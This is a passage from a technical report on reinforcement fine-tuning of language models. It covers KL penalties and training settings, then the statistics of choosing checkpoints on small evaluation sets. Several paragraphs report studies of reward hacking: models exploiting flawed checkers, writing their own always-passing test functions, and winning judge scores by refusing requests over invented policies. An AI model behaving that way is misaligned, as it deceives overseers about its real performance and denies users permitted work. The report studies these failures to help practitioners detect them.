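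They also trained on smaller sets and compared the results on 166 of the benchmark problems. The base model solved 60. Training on 100 problems from public code raised that to 68, and training on 100 from the benchmark itself raised it to 94, close to the 97 reached with the full 1,000. A small job can therefore look very successful if its test and training prompts come from the same collection, but a customer whose real traffic differs from that collection may see much less of the gain.

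When OpenAI, AWS, Cosine and Mako found a fault, they repaired the grader or the prompt. None of them reports using an earlier checkpoint from the faulty run. Retraining on a few hundred prompts is often affordable, and if the model learns to exploit the fault early, the checkpoints from before then will have improved little. An earlier checkpoint could be much more useful in a longer run that went wrong late, but these companies published no per-step scores that would show how much more.

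## Evidence on KL penalties, learning rate, epochs and other settings

Going back to an earlier checkpoint limits the damage after a run has gone wrong. A KL penalty, a lower learning rate or fewer epochs might prevent some of that damage, but only if the setting reduces how far the model drifts in reaching a given grader score. A setting that only makes the model follow the same path more slowly delays the best checkpoint without improving it.

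### How a KL penalty changes an update

In GRPO, every token in an answer (a word or piece of a word) gets the answer's advantage as its weight in the update. A KL penalty of strength β changes that weight to

advantage + β × (r − 1)

where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), gives the formula in a slightly more general form.

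Answer B in the earlier four-answer example had an advantage of +0.63. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, r is 0.56, and at β = 0.1 the token's weight falls to 0.59. If training has lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, r is 5 and the weight rises to 1.03. Both changes in weight pull the model back towards the reference.

The penalty pulls unevenly because r can't be negative, so it never takes more than β off a token's weight, however rare the token was in the base model. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 as the recommended β in verl, an open training library. At that value, the penalty hardly changes the weight of a trick that scores well, though small changes at every step can add up.

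The code also has to estimate KL from the tokens the model happens to sample. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two usual formulas:

k1 = −ln r

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". The trained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the base model gives it 0.5, and the trained model samples "yes". Then r is 0.556 and −ln r is 0.588, so k3 is 0.556 − 1 + 0.588, or 0.14. The table shows both estimates for this model and for one that has barely changed from the base model.

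| Trained model's probability of "yes" | Estimator | If it samples "yes" | If it samples "no" | Average (the true KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | k1 | 0.095 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
| 0.55 | k3 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

Both formulas are correct on average, but k3 is never negative and varies much less between samples while the models are close. By the time the probability reaches 0.9, k3 is no longer steadier, and a KL estimate from a few answers can be far off with either formula.

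An estimator that is right on average can still push the model in the wrong direction. Training code can subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both places on competition mathematics with an exact checker. With k1 in the loss, the penalty's push on the model averages out to zero, so it only adds noise, and several runs became unstable. With k3 in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely. Runs with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss were stable.

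GRPO normally uses k3 in the loss, as in the formula above, but k1 in the reward did better in tests by Shah and colleagues. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on science questions, which were outside the training subject. A value of β that worked in one library may therefore behave quite differently in another that uses a different version of the penalty.

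### Two KL readings that mean different things

Fireworks AI describes two KL metrics in its training logs. `ppo_kl` compares the current model with the previous one, and Fireworks says it should stay near zero when there is one update per batch of answers. `ref_kld` compares the current model with the base model, starts near zero and rises gradually. Only `ref_kld` measures drift, so a customer who sees only `ppo_kl` could easily conclude that the model has hardly changed. The company's example code doesn't always log `ref_kld`, so a customer may have to add the k3 formula by hand.

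The KL between the starting model and the final one can be much larger than the KL of a single update, because KL grows roughly with the square of distance when the changes are small. If 100 updates each have a KL of 0.0001 nats and all go in the same direction, the model ends up about 100 times as far from the start as one update would take it, with a KL of about 1 nat.

Replacing the reference model hides drift in the same way. If the code in this example replaced the reference every 10 updates, measured KL would repeatedly climb to about 0.01 nats and drop to zero, while the distance from the base model kept growing. The penalty would slow the drift without limiting its eventual size.

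For Amazon's Nova models on SageMaker, `refit_freq` sets how often the reference model updates. The sample recipe in AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* sets it to 4 and sets `kl_loss_coef`, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0.0, so a customer who copies the recipe trains without a penalty. A customer who raises the weight but leaves `refit_freq` at 4 probably penalises only movement over the last few steps. Raising `refit_freq` would tie the model to an older version, but it would also make validation rarer, because AWS counts the interval between validation runs in reference updates. AWS doesn't list KL among the metrics for these jobs, so the effect of either change is hard to see.

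### The dispute over tasks with checkable answers

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty altogether because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from the starting model. With this recipe, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% under ordinary GRPO. The breakdown of that gain covers five other changes, such as skipping prompts that the model always or never solves, but not the removal of the penalty. The result therefore shows that a run can succeed without the penalty, but not whether removing it helped.

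*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO, gives a better argument for dropping the KL penalty. A reward model learns from a particular model's answers and becomes less reliable on unfamiliar ones, so it makes sense to keep the trained model close to that model. A program that compares the final number with the right answer is just as reliable on unfamiliar answers, so this reason for the penalty doesn't apply. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that a reference model needs. The paper sets β to zero throughout, so it doesn't compare training with and without the penalty either.

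NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) supports using a very small penalty, with β at 0.0001. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason step by step, and argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to models that haven't already been trained to do this. Compared with no penalty, β = 0.0001 slowed the collapse in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's answers are. The formula for token weights suggests how such a small β could matter. If training has cut a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.0001, r is 5,000, and multiplying it by β adds about 0.5 to the token's weight on the rare occasions when it appears.

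NVIDIA had a different problem with a fixed reference. As the model moved away from it, the KL penalty came to dominate training and progress slowed. NVIDIA therefore reset the reference to a recent version of the model when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The survey calls this technique ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) and reports that standard training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps.

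NVIDIA's evidence suggests that resets help. When NVIDIA extended the first run, performance on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply, and training recovered after a reset. However, each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates, and NVIDIA sometimes changed the data, the reward or the number of answers per prompt at the same time. These results therefore can't show how much the new reference contributed.

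Shah and colleagues varied only the KL penalty, setting its weight, β, to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. In both stable set-ups, the smaller values gave higher accuracy. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the answers come from a copy of the model that is several updates old. With copies 5, 10 or 20 updates old, training without a penalty was unstable, and β = 0.005 stabilized it. Nova's sample recipe is also asynchronous, but it allows answers from a copy at most two updates old, so the lack of a penalty may do no harm.

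When the grader is always right, a strong KL penalty reduces accuracy, and a weak one mainly keeps training stable. Most customers can't assume their grader is that reliable.

### What happens when the grader is flawed

Even a program that checks answers can be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train a model against a flawed checker, starting from a version that already gave many wrong answers the checker accepted. In a run of only 320 sampled answers, the share the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repeats showed the same pattern.

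At the start of training, about 44% of the accepted answers were correct. If training had only removed the rejected answers and kept the rest in their original proportions, accuracy would have risen to about 44%, far above its final level. A KL penalty favours that outcome, because the penalized optimum preserves the base model's proportions among answers with equal scores.

A KL penalty can also make results worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting in which training made exploits less common among accepted answers than they had been for the base model. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 cancelled that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Whether a penalty helps therefore depends on how the model would have changed without it, which a customer doesn't know in advance.

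In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained on coding tasks could cheat by writing their own test function that always passed. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating but also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within three points of the untrained model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same tradeoff for medical answers. Both results fit the finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty acts much like stopping early.

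Other tests found that KL penalties had little effect. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models searched for loopholes in simulated systems of rules, and a KL penalty changed their behaviour only marginally. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports no improvement from a penalty when a small judge graded the answers and a larger "gold" judge measured quality. The gold judge is an imperfect measure, however, because some of the trained models earned high scores from it by refusing the request, inventing a policy that the request supposedly broke, and declaring the refusal appropriate.

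*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty is a last resort because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without correcting the reward. Training still optimises for the same flawed score, but keeps the model closer to the reference model.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose penalising the size of the gradient, which training uses to set the direction and size of each change to the weights. A large gradient suggests that a slight change in the model would change the reward sharply, and they argue that such sharp peaks in reward often come from flaws in the grader. This worked better than a KL penalty with reward models, rule-based mathematics rewards and language-model judges.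 Their theory doesn't cover flaws that reward a broad range of answers, and hosted services don't offer this penalty.

Customers may be able to use gradient growth as a warning sign. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' runs with a judge, the gradient grew just as the model began to exploit the judge and true accuracy collapsed. Bedrock reports the size of the gradient during a job, and AWS treats sustained growth or extreme spikes as possible signs of a bad learning rate, badly scaled rewards or numerical trouble. Exploitation is another possible cause, so a rise is a good reason to read some answers from that part of the run.

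A customer who can set the KL penalty coefficient β still needs to compare models, because choosing β well takes a separate run and an independent score for each value tried.

### Drift and the loss of earlier abilities

A customer may also care about abilities the grader never tests. For example, a model trained on security questionnaires might get worse at following general instructions. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) examined whether KL predicts this kind of forgetting.

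In one study, researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, some with GRPO and some with supervised fine-tuning. The language models were three-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, trained on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested on six unrelated benchmarks. As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their earlier abilities stayed almost unchanged, even though the runs had no KL penalty. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost more of their earlier abilities when they reached similar results on the new task.

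KL from the base model, measured on prompts from the new task, explained much of the difference in forgetting. A curve based on KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. KL(base ‖ trained) worked best. This is the reverse of the direction that penalties normally use, though the usual direction did nearly as well in the small experiment.

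Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own answers, making some more common and others rarer. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards text it would never have written. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this in the small experiment by constructing supervised examples that required the least possible KL divergence from the starting model. Training on those examples caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

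*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with GRPO, but a weaker link between forgetting and KL. Across models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and the loss of other abilities was 0.52, which means KL accounts for about 27% of the variation in that loss. The KL figures came from only 100 examples, so measurement noise may partly explain the weaker link.

Low drift is thus a mildly reassuring sign about other abilities, but testing the candidate checkpoints on a few unrelated tasks is more direct.

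### Learning rate, epochs and batch size

Ordinary training settings can greatly affect accuracy. Chen and colleagues searched over six of them, including the learning rate, the KL weight and the number of answers per prompt. Compared with verl's recommended values, the settings they found raised a Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 83.5% to 88.2%, and a Llama model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 23.0% to 48.6%. They changed the settings together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. All the tasks had known answers and accuracy was the only outcome, so the search provides little evidence about which settings protect against a flawed grader.

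They also abandoned a trial if KL rose too fast for several steps in a row. Fireworks warns that a sudden jump in `ref_kld` may mean reward hacking or a badly chosen KL weight.

In a published test, AWS varied only the learning rate. It trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 GSM8K problems at rates spanning seven orders of magnitude, and measured validation reward on 256 other problems. Each run lasted one epoch, with 64 problems per batch and 16 answers per problem. With LoRA, the best rates were between 0.0001 and 0.001. Training could collapse outside the best range with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, although LoRA worked over a wider range of rates.

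One epoch at that batch size is only about 16 batches. A low learning rate may have scored badly because the model had too little time to learn, so the test favours rates that work quickly. A customer who plans to run 12 epochs could reasonably start with a lower rate. AWS measured reward but not KL, so the test also can't show whether a lower rate reaches the same reward with less drift.

In principle, lowering the learning rate should produce a better model only when the original rate is too high. Very large updates overshoot, and the model drifts without improving. Once updates are small enough to avoid this, halving the rate and doubling the number of steps should produce roughly the same model. A lower rate can still help in practice. If the service saves a checkpoint every 20 steps, consecutive checkpoints will behave more alike, so one is more likely to fall near the peak, although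 the customer still has to find out which.

The number of epochs mainly determines when the run ends. Cutting a job from ten epochs to five prevents the drift that would occur in the last five, but doesn't change how much the model drifts to reach a given score.

Setting the number of epochs in advance fixes the stopping point before the results are known. If the learning rate stays constant, the first five epochs of a ten-epoch run produce much the same models as a five-epoch run, so one long run with saved checkpoints gives the customer both options. This isn't true if the rate falls on a schedule tied to the job's length, because the five-epoch job then takes smaller steps near its end than the ten-epoch job does at the same point.

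Batch size changes the number of updates as well as their quality. With 1,000 prompts and six epochs, a batch size of 32 gives about 188 training steps, and a batch size of 128 gives about 47. A customer who changes the batch size therefore can't assume the same step number will still be best. AWS suggests raising the batch size above its usual 128 if the loss is erratic or the reward isn't improving.

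Larger batches average out random errors in the scores, which may reduce how much the model drifts at random before it reaches a given reward. AWS published no measurements of this. Larger batches don't remove consistent errors, so if a judge always overrates a confident opening, the model gets a clearer signal to use that opening.

### Answers per prompt, adapter size and clipping

Sampling more answers to each prompt gives GRPO a better estimate of the average score but takes more compute. It also gives the model more chances to find a rare answer, either a real solution or a way to exploit the grader.

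GRPO's scaling strengthens this effect. If one answer out of G scores 1 and the rest score 0, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 1.7 for a group of 4 and 3.9 for a group of 16. The larger group is four times as likely to contain the rare answer, but each answer counts for a quarter as much in the group's average. These effects cancel, so the expected push towards the rare answer grows with the advantage, by a factor of about 2.2. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the larger group raises the expected push by only 25%.

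Sampling more answers per prompt can make a model learn to exploit the grader in fewer steps. It also speeds up learning of the intended task, so it is unclear whether it changes the drift at a given score. Testing earlier checkpoints makes sense after raising this number.

Dr. GRPO also removes a source of unwanted length. Ordinary GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer, which encourages longer wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that removing this division stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer. A customer who sees answers lengthen in a GRPO job should suspect the grader first, but the algorithm may be part of the cause.

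Adapter rank sets the size of the added weights that LoRA trains. Bedrock uses a rank of 32, but AWS used a rank of 1, the smallest possible, in its learning-rate test. The rank-1 adapter came within about 5.5% of the best validation reward from full fine-tuning. If an adapter that small can learn to solve mathematics problems better, it can probably also learn to open every explanation with the same sentence, so a low rank is unlikely to do much to prevent such habits.

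In a small image experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. Small weight changes can cause large changes in behaviour, so limiting them is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour.

Clipping is also a weak limit on how much a model can change over a whole run. It removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set fraction, usually 20%, within one round of updates. The next round applies the same limit to the new probability, so a token can go from a probability of 0.001 to 0.9 in 38 rounds. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28% to help rare tokens become more common, which reduces this to 28 rounds, fewer than in many hosted jobs.

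## How a small evaluation set misleads the choice of checkpoint

Whatever settings they use, customers choose a checkpoint based on scores from a limited number of prompts. In the log entry that OpenAI published, the validation reward of 0.675 was an average over 20 graded answers (4,820 grader prompt tokens divided by an average of 241 per answer). The training reward for the same step was an average over about 500 answers.

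### The error in one score

If each answer simply passes or fails, the standard error of a score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the pass rate and n is the number of prompts. This is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the same checkpoint would get on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. For p = 0.675 and n = 20, it is 0.105. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side, which should contain the true score about 95% of the time, runs from 0.47 to 0.88.

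The true error was probably a little smaller. The 20 answers earned 13.5 points in total, so at least one got partial credit, and partial credit reduces the spread. The calculation also assumes 20 different prompts. If the job sampled two answers to each of ten prompts, the error could be larger.

Validation reward is steadier than training reward, but it can still be wrong. If the 20 validation prompts happen to be easy, every reading in the run will be too high by a similar amount, and the graph will look just as smooth.

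Even the largest validation file OpenAI accepted, 1,000 examples, leaves a standard error of 1.4 points at a pass rate of 70%.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose a run produces ten checkpoints that all have a true score of 0.70. The customer measures each one on 100 pass-or-fail prompts, which gives each score a standard error of 4.6 points, and we assume for now that the ten errors are independent. The customer then picks the checkpoint with the highest score, which is highest only by luck. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so selection bias adds about 1.54 × 4.6 = 7 points and the chosen checkpoint's expected score is about 0.77.

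| Prompts | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Expected score of the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 | ±20 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 6.5 | ±13 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 4.6 | ±9 | 0.77 |
| 300 | 2.6 | ±5 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | ±3 | 0.72 |

All ten checkpoints are equally good here, so it doesn't matter which one the customer chooses, but believing the 0.77 can do harm. If the base model's true score is 0.73, the customer will probably conclude that training helped, even though every checkpoint is worse than the base model.

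The bias grows slowly with the number of checkpoints. On 100 prompts, it is about 4 points for three checkpoints and 9 for thirty. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which simulates the same problem in randomized experiments, finds that the bias is largest when samples are small, measurements are noisy and the candidates are nearly tied. When one candidate is clearly better, the bias is small and correcting for it can make the estimate worse.

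### What shared prompts cancel

Independent errors are a pessimistic assumption, because customers normally test every checkpoint on the same prompts. If the prompts are easy, all ten scores go up together, and this has no effect on which checkpoint wins. Only the part of the error that belongs to each checkpoint alone can produce a false winner. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of ρ, that part has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) times the full standard error, and for ten equal checkpoints

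selection bias = 1.54 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With 100 prompts, the bias falls from 7 points to 5 when ρ is 0.5, and to about 2 when ρ is 0.9.

A customer can estimate ρ, the correlation between two checkpoints' results on the same prompts, from q, the share of prompts that one checkpoint passes and the other fails. If both checkpoints have a pass rate of p, ρ is 1 − q / (2p(1 − p)). For checkpoints that pass 70% of prompts and disagree on 20%, ρ is 0.52, so the highest-scoring checkpoint's expected score is 0.75, instead of the 0.77 expected if the results were uncorrelated.

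Every score still contains the shared error, which is typically about 3 points in either direction at ρ = 0.5 and 100 prompts. This matters when the customer asks whether the top-scoring checkpoint is good enough to deploy, rather than which checkpoint is best.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much error candidates share when they are scored on the same questions. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and the errors in the rewrites' measured gains had correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.56. A ρ of about 0.5 is a reasonable starting guess for checkpoints too, although they differ from rewritten instructions and neighbouring checkpoints are probably more alike than distant ones.

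Their model also covers checkpoints whose true scores differ. Suppose the true scores of ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the error from scoring each one on 100 prompts has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The checkpoint with the highest measured score will appear to lead the average checkpoint by nearly 7 points. A little under half of that lead is real, because the real share equals the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance, or 9 / (9 + 10.2). With 400 prompts, the apparent lead would shrink to about 5 points and the real lead would grow from about 3 points to about 4. The chosen checkpoint would therefore be about 1 point better, and its measured score would be much closer to its true score.

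When Hu and Tang chose rewrites on only 16 questions, the winner's real lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. They could correct much of this overstatement by using the scores to estimate what share of the lead was real, then shrinking the lead to that share. On average, the corrected leads were within 0.6 points of the real ones, compared with 5.0 points before correction, but the estimate from any single run was rough.

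### Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts

Sharing prompts also makes it easier to tell two checkpoints apart. In a paired comparison, the customer subtracts one checkpoint's result from the other's on each prompt. Prompts that both pass or both fail contribute zero, so all the evidence comes from the disagreements. If the checkpoints disagree on a share q of prompts and their pass rates differ by Δ, the per-prompt difference has a variance of q − Δ². The number of prompts needed is

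n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − Δ²) / Δ²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good checkpoints will appear to differ only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real difference of size Δ 80% of the time.

Suppose that on 12.5% of all prompts checkpoint B passes and checkpoint A fails, and that on another 7.5% A passes and B fails. The two disagree on 20% of prompts, and B's pass rate is 5 percentage points higher. The formula gives a sample size of 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 620 prompts.

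| True difference | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 230 |
| 20 points | Impossible | 30 | 50 |

If the customer tested A and B on separate sets of prompts, they would need about 1,250 prompts for each to detect the same 5-point difference at these pass rates. For graders that give partial credit, the variance of the per-prompt differences replaces q − Δ² in the formula. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, about 200 prompts are enough to detect a 5-point difference.

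A disagreement rate of 20% is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most evaluations, the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at a pass rate of 70%. Those models were often unrelated, though, and successive checkpoints of one run may disagree less. For Hu and Tang's rewritten instructions, the variances were between about 0.03 and 0.2.

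A customer who just has to deploy something doesn't need a statistically significant result. If two checkpoints disagree on 20% of prompts, picking the higher scorer on 100 prompts finds the better one about 87% of the time when they differ by 5 points. When they differ by 2 points, it does so only about 67% of the time, but a wrong choice loses only 2 points. The larger numbers in the table matter when the customer needs a reason to accept a checkpoint with a drawback, such as a later one that has drifted further or one that uses four times as many reasoning tokens.

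The formula also assumes that the customer chose the two checkpoints before seeing any scores. If the customer picks the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints and compares it with the base model on the same 100 prompts, the test will show a "significant" improvement far more than 5% of the time even when no checkpoint is better than the base model. The customer needs to make that comparison on prompts that weren't used to pick the checkpoint.

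### More prompts or more answers

Fresh prompts can be expensive, especially if an expert has to write a reference answer for each, so customers may prefer to sample more answers to the prompts they already have. This reduces only part of the error. A score varies because some prompts are harder than others, and because the model can pass a prompt on one attempt and fail it on the next. With m answers to each of n prompts,

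variance of the score = (variance between prompts + variance between answers / m) / n

Suppose a checkpoint passes half of the prompts every time and each of the others 40% of the time. Its overall pass rate is 0.70, the variance in pass rate between prompts is 0.09, and the average variance between answers to the same prompt is 0.12.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Graded answers | Standard error (points) |
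|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 16 | 1,600 | 3.1 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.3 |

With 100 prompts, the error never falls below 3.0 points, however many answers the customer pays to grade. For a fixed number of graded answers, grading one answer per prompt across as many prompts as possible is always at least as accurate as grading several answers per prompt.

Repeating a test can also make a result look more certain than it is. OpenAI tested its trained medical model three times and the scores agreed to within about a point, but all three tests used the same 100 questions. The agreement shows that randomness in sampling the model's answers had little effect on the average. It doesn't show how the model would do on another 100 questions. Wang makes the same criticism of training curves, which plot scores on one set of questions tested repeatedly.

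Extra answers per prompt help more when two checkpoints are compared on the same prompts, because the difficulty of each prompt largely cancels. In the example above, suppose a later checkpoint passes the hard prompts 50% of the time instead of 40%, which raises the overall pass rate by 5 points. With one answer to each of 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference is also 5 points, so the improvement is easy to miss. With 16 answers per prompt, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

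That case is favourable because the improvement is spread evenly over the hard prompts. If A and B each get the same result every time they attempt a given prompt, and they disagree on 20% of prompts, the standard error on 100 prompts stays at 4.4 points however many answers the customer samples per prompt. The customer can find out which case applies by sampling a few more answers to the prompts on which the two checkpoints disagree.

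Wang's measurements suggest that the favourable case is common. In paired comparisons, variation between answers usually exceeded variation between prompts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates the smallest difference that would reach 5% significance for two typical models:

| Comparison | Detectable difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
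| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

Wang used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, which is the closest case to a customer's. The standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of that from randomness in the answers. With one answer per task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Customers who have already scored the neighbouring checkpoints can do this without any further scoring, though averaging will blur a peak that lasts for only one or two checkpoints.

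Lowering the model's sampling temperature does not solve the problem. On another programming test, it reduced the variation between answers but increased the variation between prompts, and the total stayed about the same. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance between the two kinds of variation may differ for rubric scores.

### What careful selection gained in practice

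*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measures selection bias on real checkpoints. It uses 75 completed runs, mostly on mathematics, with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. The runs used supervised fine-tuning, so they are only a partial guide to reinforcement fine-tuning.

In each run, the test questions were split in half, and the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half was compared with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. Almost all of the apparent gain was selection bias, even though each half contained between 250 and 2,000 questions.

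Larger selection sets helped a little. Going from 32 examples to just over 300 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on new mathematics questions by 0.32 points. In 12 new runs on common-sense questions, going from 32 to 1,024 raised it by 0.87 points. But even with the full sets, Chang and colleagues could not show that choosing a checkpoint was better than keeping the last one. The average gains were 0.01 and 0.09 points, both within the margin of error.

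The choice of measure had a bigger effect than the number of examples. With the full evaluation set, checkpoints chosen by the accuracy of their generated answers scored 0.71 points higher in mathematics and 1.05 higher in common sense than those chosen by validation loss, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the reference answers. A customer with a limited budget would have done better measuring accuracy on 32 examples than validation loss on ten times as many.

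Chang and colleagues also tried choosing the checkpoint whose answers most often matched the most common answer among all the checkpoints, which requires no reference answers. This method did about as well as choosing by accuracy. It could be risky in reinforcement fine-tuning, because if most of the checkpoints were saved after the model began exploiting the grader, the most common answer may be the exploit.

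Small evaluation sets mislead most when the checkpoints are similar in quality, and then a wrong choice makes little difference. In a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by only 3.5 points, and the last one was usually close to the best. Choosing a checkpoint can still be worthwhile, because even a small set can detect a collapse if the score measures real quality. In Yang and colleagues' science run, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points after its peak. According to the sample-size table, 50 prompts would usually be enough to detect a drop of that size.

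### Using the same set for run after run

Most customers read the results of their first run, change the grader or a setting, and train again, usually with the same selection set. Five runs with six checkpoints each produce 30 candidates. On 100 prompts with a ρ of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 30 equally good checkpoints would on average score almost 7 points too high.

The real bias can be larger, because later runs depend on earlier results. A customer who sees that the model failed three questions about encryption in the selection set may add encryption to the grader's rubric. The next model will do better on those questions, partly because the customer has tuned the training to them, even though the model never trained on the selection set.

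In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned the settings of small classifiers to minimise error on held-out examples. Averaged over 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each, the held-out error kept falling as tuning went on, but the true error stopped falling after 30 to 40 rounds and then rose.

The same thing happened on real data. Cawley and Talbot compared a simple classifier with a more flexible version that had a separate setting for each input. The flexible version could in principle always match the simple one, but it was significantly better on only one of 13 datasets and worse on most of the others. On a heart-disease dataset, it scored better on the measure used for tuning but had an error rate of 22.8% on new patients, against 16.7% for the simple version. The extra settings had given the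 tuning more ways to fit chance patterns in the data. A customer who tries many combinations of learning rate, batch size and grader wording on one small set runs a similar risk.

Cawley and Talbot also point out that, for choosing between models, a measure with a constant bias and little noise can work better than an unbiased but noisy one. A judge that overrates every checkpoint by 5 points will still rank them correctly. This does not apply to a judge whose bias grows during training, as happens in overoptimization.

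### Limiting what each test reveals

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a method for reusing held-out data safely. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If not, the analyst gets the held-out score with random noise added. Each answer reveals so little about the held-out examples that the analyst can't easily tune a model to them.

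The number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often. With a few hundred prompts, however, the noise needed for a useful guarantee would probably hide the differences a customer cares about. The method also protects only against overfitting, not against a flawed grader.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler rule for machine-learning contests, where teams submit predictions many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The rule releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the team learns nothing from small, accidental improvements.

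Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard based on 4,000 yes-or-no labels by submitting random guesses, keeping those that scored at least 50%, and combining them by majority vote. The combination scored well on the leaderboard but no better than chance on other labels. Similarly, 50 sets of random answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, selected and combined in the same way, should score about 65% on those questions.

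When a leaderboard reports every score precisely, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 can multiply it by ten. Under the Ladder, the possible error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, so the same increase in submissions multiplies it by less than 1.5.

One version of the Ladder sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference. A customer could apply this rule by hand, replacing the current best checkpoint only if a new one beats it by that much. With 100 prompts and 20% disagreement between the two checkpoints, the margin would be about 4.5 points.

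### Why contests showed so little overfitting

These warnings imply that contests with thousands of submissions should show serious overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, using 120 contests on Kaggle, a platform that scores submissions on a public set during the contest and on a private set at the end. If teams had overfitted the public set, their private scores should have been lower than their public scores.

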